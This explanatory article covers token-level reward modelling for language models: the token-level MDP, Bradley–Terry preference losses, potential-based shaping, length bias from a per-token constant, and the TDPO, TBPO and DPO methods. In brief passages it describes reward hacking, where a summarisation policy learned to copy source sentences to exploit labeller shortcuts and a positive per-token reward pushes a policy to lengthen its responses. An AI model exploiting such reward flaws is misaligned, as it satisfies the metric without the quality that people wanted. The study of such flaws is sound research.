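# Token-level reward modelling for language models and the correction of length bias

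## Text generation as a sequence of token choices

A large language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. People who judge the result usually read a whole response and decide whether it is better or worse than another. Token-level reward modelling is the attempt to derive a score for each token from these judgements.

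Two responses to the same question seldom contain the same number of tokens, so a poorly chosen rule for combining token scores into one response score can favour long or short responses regardless of their quality. Learned scores can also rise with length for reasons unrelated to quality. Length bias is the part of a reward model's dependence on response length that quality does not explain.

The prompt is the text given to the model, and the response is the text it generates. A response ends when the model emits the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary item that means "stop", or when it reaches a length limit. At every step, the model chooses between the end-of-sequence token and all other tokens. Response length therefore depends on the model's token choices, and training that changes those choices can also change length.

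### The three stages of training

Most training on human judgements follows a scheme called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model trained to continue web text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. In the second, reward modelling, people compare responses to the same prompt. Each comparison yields a preference pair, with one response labelled chosen and the other rejected. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give the chosen response the higher score.

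The third stage is policy optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the policy is the language model. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Training also penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first stage.

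OpenAI's InstructGPT models made this recipe standard. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human data, and labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. The labellers who produced training data were screened and instructed, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data 69.6% of the time. Where labellers disagree, no method of distributing reward over tokens can recover a signal that the labels lack.

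According to Lambert, RLHF has since become one part of a longer post-training process, in which developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and sometimes combine the skills of several specialist models in a single model.

### The token-level Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a chain of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the general definition that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule for the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, fill in those parts for a language model. Write x for the prompt and y = (y₁, …, y_T) for a response of T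 tokens. The token-level MDP then has these pieces:

- The state sₜ is the text so far, that is, the prompt x followed by the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁.
- The action aₜ is the next token yₜ, which may be the end-of-sequence token.
- The transition appends the action to the state. It involves no chance.
- The start state s₁ is a prompt drawn from some distribution over prompts.
- The episode terminates at the end-of-sequence token, or after a maximum of H tokens.
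- The discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones, is usually 1, so nothing shrinks.

Text generation differs from most reinforcement learning problems because its transition rule is known. Controlling a thermostat requires learning how fast the room warms up, but a language model's environment only appends each chosen token to the text so far. All the uncertainty is in the reward. The discount factor γ can bias the model towards short responses. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 300-token response would count at the first token for about a twentieth of its size, so discounting alone would make a good long answer score lower than an equally good short one.

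A policy might answer the prompt "Is 7 a prime number?" with three tokens: "Yes", a full stop, and the end-of-sequence token. In state s₁, which is the prompt alone, the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and picks it. State s₂ is the prompt plus "Yes". Here the policy picks the full stop, which has probability 0.6; much of the remaining probability might go to a comma that leads into an explanation. State s₃ adds the full stop. The end-of-sequence token now has probability 0.9, and picking it ends the episode. The probability of the whole response is the product of the three probabilities, 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432.

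The value V(s) of a state s is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards under the policy. The advantage of a token is the expected sum of rewards if the policy chooses that token, minus V(s). Because the transition is deterministic and γ is 1, the advantage of yₜ is rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward on that token.

### The whole response as one action

The bandit formulation, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", describes the same process more simply by treating the whole response as a single action. The policy receives the prompt x, generates a response y and receives one reward r(x, y), and the episode ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts this trajectory-wise view with the token-wise view of the MDP.

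The bandit formulation matches the way people give feedback, and the standard statistical model of that feedback adopts it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a score and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over the preference pairs.

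Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and developers set one by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

To compute the score r(x, y), developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with a small linear layer that outputs one number. In the default design that Lambert describes, the score is the output at the last token of the response, usually the end-of-sequence token, because a network that works from left to right has processed the whole response only at that point. This is a final-token reward model. The same layer could also output a number at every earlier token, but the training loss doesn't use those numbers, so they need not be meaningful.

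Giving each response a single score departed from the work that RLHF grew out of. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from human choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed that every step had a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring a clip depended on the sum of its rewards. They applied no discount, which they noted was equivalent to assuming that the judge is indifferent to when things happen in the clip. Both clips in a pair had the same number of steps, so neither could get a higher sum by being longer.

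Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied preference learning to text and gave each response a single score. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, since early trials had shown that people struggle to give consistent absolute ratings. On tasks of style, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, 5,000 of these choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. These continuations were all 24 tokens long, so length could not vary here either. Even at that length, the bandit formulation has about 10¹¹³ possible actions, because the model, GPT-2, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. On summarisation, the policy learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy, an early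 sign that a reward model can learn its labellers' shortcuts as well as their judgement.

### The reward on each token in practice

Policy optimisation mixes the two formulations. The early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, estimates the advantage of each token, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change that probability by a large amount in one update. The advantage estimates rely on a value model, another network that predicts the remaining reward at every token. PPO therefore needs a reward at every step, but a final-token reward model supplies only one number per response.

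Implementations fill the gap with a rule that both *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and Zhong and colleagues set out. Every token carries a charge for departing from the reference model, and the last token also carries the score:

rₜ = −β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ) for t < T,

r_T = r(x, y) − β log( π(y_T | s_T) / π_ref(y_T | s_T) ).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty. It is called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that log-ratio over tokens sampled from the policy. The table applies the rule to the three-token response with β = 0.05, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The reference probabilities and the reward-model score of 1.2 are invented.

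| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | KL term | Score | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.470 | −0.0235 | 0 | −0.0235 |
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.223 | +0.0112 | 0 | +0.0112 |
| End of sequence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.0203 | 1.2 | 1.1797 |
| Whole response | 0.432 | 0.225 | 0.652 | −0.0326 | 1.2 | 1.1674 |

The full stop gets a small bonus because the policy made it less likely than the reference model did. The KL penalty is guaranteed to be non-negative only on average, not for each token. The bottom row also shows that splitting the penalty across tokens does not change the total. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the token rewards add up to r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the quantity that a bandit formulation would maximise. Only the distribution of rewards over tokens differs, with a 300-token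 response receiving 300 KL terms but one score.

Some versions add an explicit term for length. The PPO procedure in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that reaches the length limit.

Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in how developers learn the reward as if for a bandit problem and then optimise it token by token. The InstructGPT paper calls the environment a bandit and, within a few lines, adds a per-token KL penalty and a value function. However, the same policy is best under both formulations when γ = 1 and the score comes at the end, because a policy's expected total reward is then the same in each. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly treats RLHF as a bandit problem even after defining it over tokens.

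The practical disagreement is about credit, or how much each token should gain or lose from the final score. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the whole generation can be treated as one action, since the reward arrives only when the response is complete. Its preferred method, REINFORCE, moves the policy's parameters in the direction R ∇log π(y | x), where R is the response's total reward. Because log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, this equals the sum of R ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ), so every token receives the same credit. A false statement in an otherwise good answer is credited as much as the true ones around it, and only averaging over many responses can distinguish the two.

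PPO's value model is supposed to assign credit to tokens more accurately. If a token raises the expected score from 0.4 to 0.9, it gets credit for the increase. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) casts doubt on this approach. With discounting, the final score contributes very little to the value estimates at early tokens, which mainly reflect future KL penalties. Setting γ = 1 removes the discounting, but early estimates remain difficult because the value model must predict the final score from a few opening words, when the response could still continue in almost any way.

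Zhong and colleagues make a theoretical case for rewarding individual tokens. They consider a learner searching for the best response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A. If it receives only a total score for each response, it may have to try all A^H of them. If it receives a reward for every token, it can abandon an opening as soon as the score falls too low, and it needs far fewer tries, provided the best response is reasonably probable under the strong model that supplies the rewards. In their smallest example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and three steps, token rewards reduce the number of tries from 8 to 4. But this assumes the learner is given correct token rewards. Preference pairs contain none, so a real system has to infer them, and errors in the inference reduce the saving.

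### Other ways to use preferences

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an alternative to PPO that does not need a value model. It samples several responses to one prompt, normalises each score using the group's mean and standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the same normalised score. Best-of-N involves no training. It samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This makes it a convenient test of a reward model, since the selected responses show which kinds of response the model scores highly, without the complications of reinforcement learning.

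Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the score in the Bradley–Terry model. This quantity is a sum of one term per token, so the trained policy also yields an implicit reward for each token.

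## Preference probabilities built from token rewards

A reward on each token needs a rule that connects it to judgements of whole responses, and the simplest rule is addition. Write y⁺ for the chosen response, which has N tokens, and y⁻ for the rejected one, which has M. The score of each response is the sum of its token rewards:

R⁺ = r(s⁺₁, y⁺₁) + … + r(s⁺_N, y⁺_N),

R⁻ = r(s⁻₁, y⁻₁) + … + r(s⁻_M, y⁻_M).

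The Bradley–Terry model then turns the difference between the sums into a probability:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(R⁺ − R⁻).

Rafailov and colleagues apply this model to the token-level MDP. Christiano and colleagues made the same assumption about video clips, except that N and M may now differ. Theoretical work on RLHF often starts from this model, including *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) and *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). The model requires only that annotators' choices depend on the total reward, not that annotators think about tokens.

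The training loss for each pair is again the negative log-likelihood, L = −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻). Suppose the chosen response has three tokens with rewards 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and the rejected response has two tokens with rewards 0.4 and 0.1. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference is 1, which gives a preference probability of about 0.73 and a loss of about 0.31.

### The gradient of one comparison

Write p for the preference probability. The derivative of L with respect to the difference R⁺ − R⁻ is −(1 − p). Every token reward enters its sum with the same weight, so for every position t

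∂L/∂r(s⁺ₜ, y⁺ₜ) = −(1 − p) and ∂L/∂r(s⁻ₜ, y⁻ₜ) = +(1 − p).

In the example, 1 − p is about 0.27. Gradient descent pushes the rewards of all three chosen tokens up and those of both rejected tokens down with this strength. Even if the annotator disliked only the second token of the rejected response, the first token gets the same downward push, because the label does not distinguish between them. As p approaches 1, the push fades equally for all tokens.

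In practice a network with parameters θ computes the rewards, and the gradient becomes

∇L = −(1 − p) [ Σₜ ∇r(s⁺ₜ, y⁺ₜ) − Σₜ ∇r(s⁻ₜ, y⁻ₜ) ].

If both responses open with the same words, those tokens have identical states and actions, so training's pushes on their rewards cancel exactly. After the first differing token, the states always differ because each contains the whole text so far. A long prefix seldom recurs in another pair, so a lookup table with a separate reward for every state and token would almost never learn which token mattered.

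A network can learn rewards for individual tokens from patterns shared across pairs because it gives similar rewards to similar tokens in similar contexts. If wrong dates occur far more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, training on many pairs lowers their reward, while the increases and decreases for the ordinary words around them roughly cancel. A polite closing phrase that is common in chosen responses also gains reward this way, whether or not any annotator cared about it.

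### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons would not settle how a response's reward divides among its tokens. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. When the new rewards are summed over a response of T tokens, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to

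Σₜ r′(sₜ, yₜ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ) + Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁).

The leftover terms vanish from the comparison under two conditions. Both responses must answer the same prompt, so that Φ(s₁) cancels, and the potential must be zero once a response has ended. If annotators compared unfinished responses, the potentials at the two cut-off points would remain and could change the probability.

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that in the token-level MDP it also leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The first four rows of the table below therefore define the same preference model. The last row adds a constant to every token's reward.

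| Token rewards | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference of sums | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| All on the last token | 0, 0, 1.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Spread evenly | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Erratic | 5, −10, 6.5 | −3, 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Original plus 0.3 per token | 0.8, 0.5, 1.1 | 0.7, 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.79 |

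Setting Φ to 0 at the prompt, −0.5 after one token, −0.7 after two and 0 at the end moves the chosen response's whole reward to its last token. The same method works for any redistribution that preserves each response's total. Only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given state, so the reward added or removed along the way is a function of that state and can serve as the potential. Comparisons of finished responses can therefore determine each response's total reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among its tokens.

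Accurate predictions of human choices are therefore no evidence that the individual token scores are right. A reward model could predict every preference correctly and still give −10 to a harmless word. If a trained model's token scores look sensible, the cause is the network's generalisation or some further constraint in the training method.

The sizes of the totals are also less secure than their order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call a preference model identifiable if unlimited data from it would recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that summed rewards fail this test when annotators never make random choices. In one counterexample, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a win or −10 with equal chances. The risky action is better on average if the win is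 worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, an annotator who compares outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so consistent labels can't distinguish the two cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent labels can, because the proportion of annotators who prefer a response determines the size of its lead. When each pair has only one label, these proportions can be estimated only indirectly, from pairs that the network treats as similar.

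### A constant on every token

The constant in the last row of the table behaves differently from shaping. Adding c to every token's reward raises the chosen sum by cN and the rejected sum by cM, so the log-odds of the preference change by c(N − M). In the example, c = 0.3 and the chosen response is one token longer, so the difference between the sums rises from 1 to 1.3 and the probability from about 0.73 to about 0.79. Writing the constant as a shaping term would require a potential that grows by c at each step, which would equal cN at the end of the chosen response instead of zero.

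At realistic response lengths, a very small constant added to each token's reward is enough to shift the preference probability noticeably. If two equally good responses have 300 and 200 tokens, an extra 0.01 per token gives the longer one a lead of 1, and so a 73% chance of being preferred. The constant may come from a single bias parameter in the output layer. In a final-token reward model it cancels when two responses are compared, but in a summed model it is added once per token, so its total effect depends on length.

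Training fits the per-token constant c to the data. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is −(1 − p)(N − M), so c rises after a pair in which the chosen response is longer and falls after a pair in which it is shorter. It stops changing when these increases and decreases balance across the dataset. If annotators picked the longer response more often than the rest of the model predicts, c ends up higher. A model that sums token rewards can therefore encode a preference for length in its average token reward. The reason for that preference cannot be determined from c, since longer answers may have contained more useful facts or annotators may have mistaken length for effort. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens would make the constant cancel, but it would also change what a token reward means.

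When the compared segments all have the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not affect the preferences, so the data cannot determine the constant. Knox and colleagues point out that it can still change which policy is best. In a grid world where each step has a reward of −1, the best policy goes straight to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy avoids the goal forever. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often forced every episode to the same length.

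In a follow-up study, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tested a fix in which segments continue past the end of an episode and every step after the end earns 0. This gives the learned rewards a fixed zero point. For text, the usual convention that nothing after the end-of-sequence token earns a reward does the same. The constant is then no longer arbitrary, but it reflects whatever relation between length and preference the annotators' choices contain. If the constant is positive, a policy trained on these rewards gains by postponing the end-of-sequence token, much as the walker gains by avoiding the goal.

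### Regret in place of reward

Summation may also be the wrong account of how people choose. In their 2022 work, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a segment of behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V\*(s) for the expected total reward from state s under an optimal policy. When transitions involve no chance, the regret of a segment is

regret = V\*(start) − [ sum of rewards + V\*(end) ].

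A segment's regret is the negative sum of the optimal advantages of its actions, where an action's optimal advantage is its value minus the value of the best action. The probability that a segment is preferred to another is σ(regret of the other segment − regret of this one).

One of their illustrations compares two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher sum of rewards. The escape ranks higher under regret, because regret also counts the value of the state in which each clip ends.

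This account requires more of annotators, who must be able to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less likely when annotators lack expertise. When luck is involved, annotators must also favour good decisions rather than good outcomes. Even so, when workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared segments from a grid-based delivery game, regret predicted their choices more accurately than summed reward did. Policies trained on rewards learned under the regret model also tended to perform better.

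That result does not carry over to ordinary preference data for language models. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V\*(start) cancels, as the 2025 paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explains. V\*(end) is zero because both responses have ended, and appending a token is deterministic. Only the difference between the two sums remains, so the regret model assigns the same probabilities as the summed-reward model, and comparisons of whole responses cannot distinguish them. Their probabilities would differ if annotators compared unfinished responses, or single turns in a conversation that continues.

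In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues treat a whole response in a conversation as one action and the user's reply as the environment's next move. Developers learn a score for such responses and then maximise it one turn at a time, ignoring later turns. This needs a justification if the score is a reward, but not if it is an optimal advantage, because an optimal advantage already includes the long-term consequences and is exactly zero for the best response in any state. The code is the same under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues take no position on whether developers should then treat writing a response as a reinforcement learning problem over tokens.

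They also studied what goes wrong when an algorithm uses a learned advantage as a reward. An exact advantage leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it is the true reward shaped with V\* as the potential. In grid worlds, an agent also learned faster from the exact advantage than from the original reward, because it provided the information needed to act well at every step. Errors in the learned advantage can create a harmful incentive to end an episode early or prolong it. Across 1,080 runs, treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75. In 73 of these, the direction of the change matched a prediction based on whether the agent could collect positive reward by moving in a loop. Text generation has no loops, since every token creates a new state, but a positive average reward per token creates a similar incentive to continue.

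### Advantages and the KL term in Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, carry the language of advantages over to text. They start with a lemma which they describe as an equivalence between the Bradley–Terry and regret models. If a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, then

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( Σₜ A(s⁺ₜ, y⁺ₜ) − Σₜ A(s⁻ₜ, y⁻ₜ) ),

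where A is the advantage under some policy. The proof is the telescoping argument again, with that policy's value function as the potential. It needs the same two conditions, a shared prompt and zero value after the end-of-sequence token.

The lemma holds for any policy, whereas Knox and colleagues define regret relative to an optimal one. The lemma therefore adds no assumption about annotators beyond the summed model. It applies even to annotators who cannot recognise an optimal response, provided that their choices follow the summed rewards.

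Rewriting rewards as advantages does not remove a preference for length either. Suppose every token carries a constant reward of 0.01 and the policy is expected to write 200 tokens in total. A token that opens a long list and raises the expected length to 250 has an advantage of 0.5 from the constant alone. Stopping at token 120 has an advantage of −0.8. The full length preference remains, but it is now concentrated on the tokens that determine the length.

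The new element in the method, which the researchers call TDPO, is its training objective. At every prefix s, the policy should maximise the expected advantage of the next token z under the reference model, minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The solution is

π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) exp( Q_ref(s, z) / β ),

where Q_ref(s, z) is the expected total reward if the policy picks z and the reference model writes the rest. Solving for the advantage gives

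A_ref(s, z) = β log( π(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) + β KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ).

The KL term is needed because advantages must average zero over tokens drawn from the reference model, but the log-ratio's average is the negative of the KL divergence. If D(y) is the sum of these divergences over all the prefixes in a response y, the response's score is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β D(y). DPO uses only the log-ratio. Both methods assume the same preference probabilities, so the extra term comes from a different objective, not from different assumptions about how annotators choose. DPO's derivation assumes that the trained policy generates the remaining tokens, while TDPO's assumes that the reference model does.

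This score leads directly to the TDPO1 loss. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the loss's gradient tends to push the policy further from the reference model on chosen responses. In a second version, TDPO2, they block the gradient through D(y⁺) and multiply the whole KL correction by a factor α, usually 0.5. These changes are practical, and TDPO2 no longer maximises the likelihood of the preference model that the derivation started from.

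They trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives its accuracy relative to the chosen responses in the test set, and its entropy, which is higher when sampled responses vary more. The f-DPO baseline is DPO with its KL penalty in the opposite direction, which TDPO also uses in D(y).

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
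|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The version derived from the theory improves on DPO's accuracy by less than a point, and most of the gain comes with the practical changes. f-DPO reaches nearly the same entropy without a token-level derivation, so the higher entropy does not indicate better credit for individual tokens either. In a separate test on film reviews, both TDPO versions achieved more reward than DPO for a given divergence from the reference model, though raising α to between 1 and 5 made the reward harder to optimise. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, TDPO2 also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than DPO, PPO or TDPO1 did. These experiments measure the trained policy's responses but do not test whether the high-scoring tokens are the ones that made a response better.

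### Comparing next tokens at different prefixes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that methods like TDPO still model a choice between whole responses and merely distribute the signal over positions. Their own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), moves the choice itself to the token. At each position t it posits a Bradley–Terry comparison between the next token of the chosen response and the next token of the rejected one:

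P(y⁺ₜ ≻ y⁻ₜ | s⁺ₜ, s⁻ₜ) = σ( S(s⁺ₜ, y⁺ₜ) − S(s⁻ₜ, y⁻ₜ) ).

The score S is the value Q_ref in the TBPO-Q variant and the advantage A_ref in TBPO-A. The probability that one prefix beats another is the product of the probabilities at each position so far.

TBPO makes a new assumption about annotators. The summed model assumes only one choice, which depends on the answers' total rewards. TBPO treats that single label as evidence about a comparison at every token position, although no annotator made those comparisons. The fortieth tokens of two answers may belong to sentences about different points, and the chosen answer may contain a false statement where the rejected one is correct.

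The product also behaves unlike the probability of an ordinary choice. With two positions and equally good tokens at each, the chosen response wins at both with probability 0.25 and loses at both with probability 0.25. In the remaining half of cases, each response wins once, and the model does not define which one an annotator would prefer. Excluding these split cases gives the same odds as a summed model that uses S as the token reward over the positions both responses share.

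Nguyen and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They call the model a surrogate derived from whole-response preferences and warn that a naive version could favour tokens that look good locally but lead to worse responses. To address this, they assign a weight to each pair of prefixes. If the chosen response is already ahead before position t, the weight reduces how much of its success is credited to the next token. TBPO-Q estimates the weight with a small extra network, and TBPO-A estimates it from the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss uses Bregman divergences, a family of error measures, to compare the ratios of token probabilities under the policy with those that the preference model implies.

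The researchers trained two models on preference data and averaged their scores on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. The baselines include TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by their estimated importance, and BPO, which applies the Bregman loss to whole responses.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
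| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TBPO has the best average on both models, while TDPO scores higher than DPO on Llama but lower on Mistral. BPO's low scores suggest that the Bregman loss alone does not explain the gain. Fixing the prefix weight at 1 lowered the Llama average to 68.37, still above every baseline, so the correction accounts for only part of the improvement. Swapping the labels on 10% of the training pairs lowered scores by about three points. Training took about 40 to 55% longer than with DPO.

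On 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, two language models acting as judges preferred TBPO-A's response to the dataset's chosen one 96% and 98% of the time, compared with 88% and 86% for DPO. TBPO's responses were also shorter than those of the other methods. Nguyen and colleagues expect better early decisions to produce more concise answers, but the way the loss handles length could also explain the difference. The loss is averaged over token positions only up to the end of the shorter response, so it does not directly raise or lower the probability of later tokens in the longer one. Because both responses contribute the same number of tokens, a constant added to every token's score cancels. All the TBPO variants in these experiments cut the longer response in this way, so the results do not separate the benefit of comparing tokens from the benefit of using equal lengths.

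## The language model's own probabilities as token rewards

A policy trained with DPO supplies an implicit reward for each token, β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ). The original derivation of DPO justified this log-ratio only as a score for whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same training loss from the token-level MDP, which justifies interpreting each token's term separately.

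### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective of KL-penalised training, which is to maximise the expected sum, over the tokens of a response, of r(sₜ, yₜ) − β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ). The penalty splits into β log π_ref, which acts like an extra reward for tokens that are likely under the reference model, and −β log π, an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for varying its choices.

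Let V\*(s) be the highest expected total from state s, counting both parts of the penalty. Let Q\*(s, z) be the same total when the next token is z, leaving out the entropy bonus for z itself. The optimal policy is then

π\*(z | s) = exp( (Q\*(s, z) − V\*(s)) / β ).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines V\*:

V\*(s) = β log Σ_z exp( Q\*(s, z) / β ).

This is the soft value function, a smoothed maximum. It approaches the value of the best token as β approaches 0, and a larger β gives the other tokens more influence.

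The Bellman equation links each step to the next:

Q\*(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + β log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁),

where V\* is zero once the response has ended. From the formula for the optimal policy, Q\* also equals V\* + β log π\*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

r(sₜ, yₜ) = β log( π\*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ) + V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁).

Summed over a response, these rewards telescope to

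Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ) = V\*(s₁) + Σₜ β log( π\*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ).

The start value V\*(s₁) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. The preference probability becomes

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( β log( π\*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π\*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ).

Replacing π\* with the policy being trained and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. The original derivation treats the whole response as one action and has a normalising term, β log Z(x), in place of V\*(s₁). The two terms are equal, and each cancels from its own derivation because it depends only on the prompt, which both responses share.

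Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each token reward function has exactly one Q\*, and that each Q\* comes from exactly one token reward function. The proof works backwards from the ends of responses and relies on text never returning to an earlier state. Every language model, even one without preference training, is therefore the optimal policy for some token reward. This means that only the preference data, and not optimality alone, can connect the reward to human judgement.

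### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "a" and "b", every response has two tokens, and the reference model always gives each token a probability of 0.5. The response "aa" gets a reward of 2 at its second token, and every other response gets 0. Let β be 1.

After a first "a", the soft value is log(0.5e² + 0.5) ≈ 1.434. After a first "b" it is 0, because no reward can follow. At the start it is log((e² + 3) / 4) ≈ 0.954. Each token's log-ratio is its reward plus the soft value after it minus the soft value before it. For "aa", the first token's log-ratio is 0 + 1.434 − 0.954, or about 0.479 from the unrounded values, and the second's is 2 + 0 − 1.434, or about 0.566.

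| Response | Reward | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.479 | 0.566 | 1.046 | 0.711 |
| ab | 0 | 0.479 | −1.434 | −0.954 | 0.096 |
| ba | 0 | −0.954 | 0 | −0.954 | 0.096 |
| bb | 0 | −0.954 | 0 | −0.954 | 0.096 |

The log-ratios in each response sum to its reward minus the start value of 0.954. The first "a" in "aa" receives nearly half of the total, although it earned no reward itself, because it made the reward reachable. In "ab", the second token has a large negative log-ratio because it put the reward out of reach. After a first "b", the second token doesn't affect the reward, so either choice scores 0.

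The log-ratio is thus an optimal advantage, which is the original reward shaped with V\* as the potential. It is therefore one of a class of equivalent rewards, not the annotator's reward for that token.

β and the reference model determine which member of the class this reward is. If the reference model gave the second "a" a probability of 0.9 after a first "a", with everything else unchanged, the two log-ratios in "aa" would become 0.555 and 0.090. Annotators would still value the finished responses as before, but most of the credit would move to the first token, because the reference model would already be likely to write the second.

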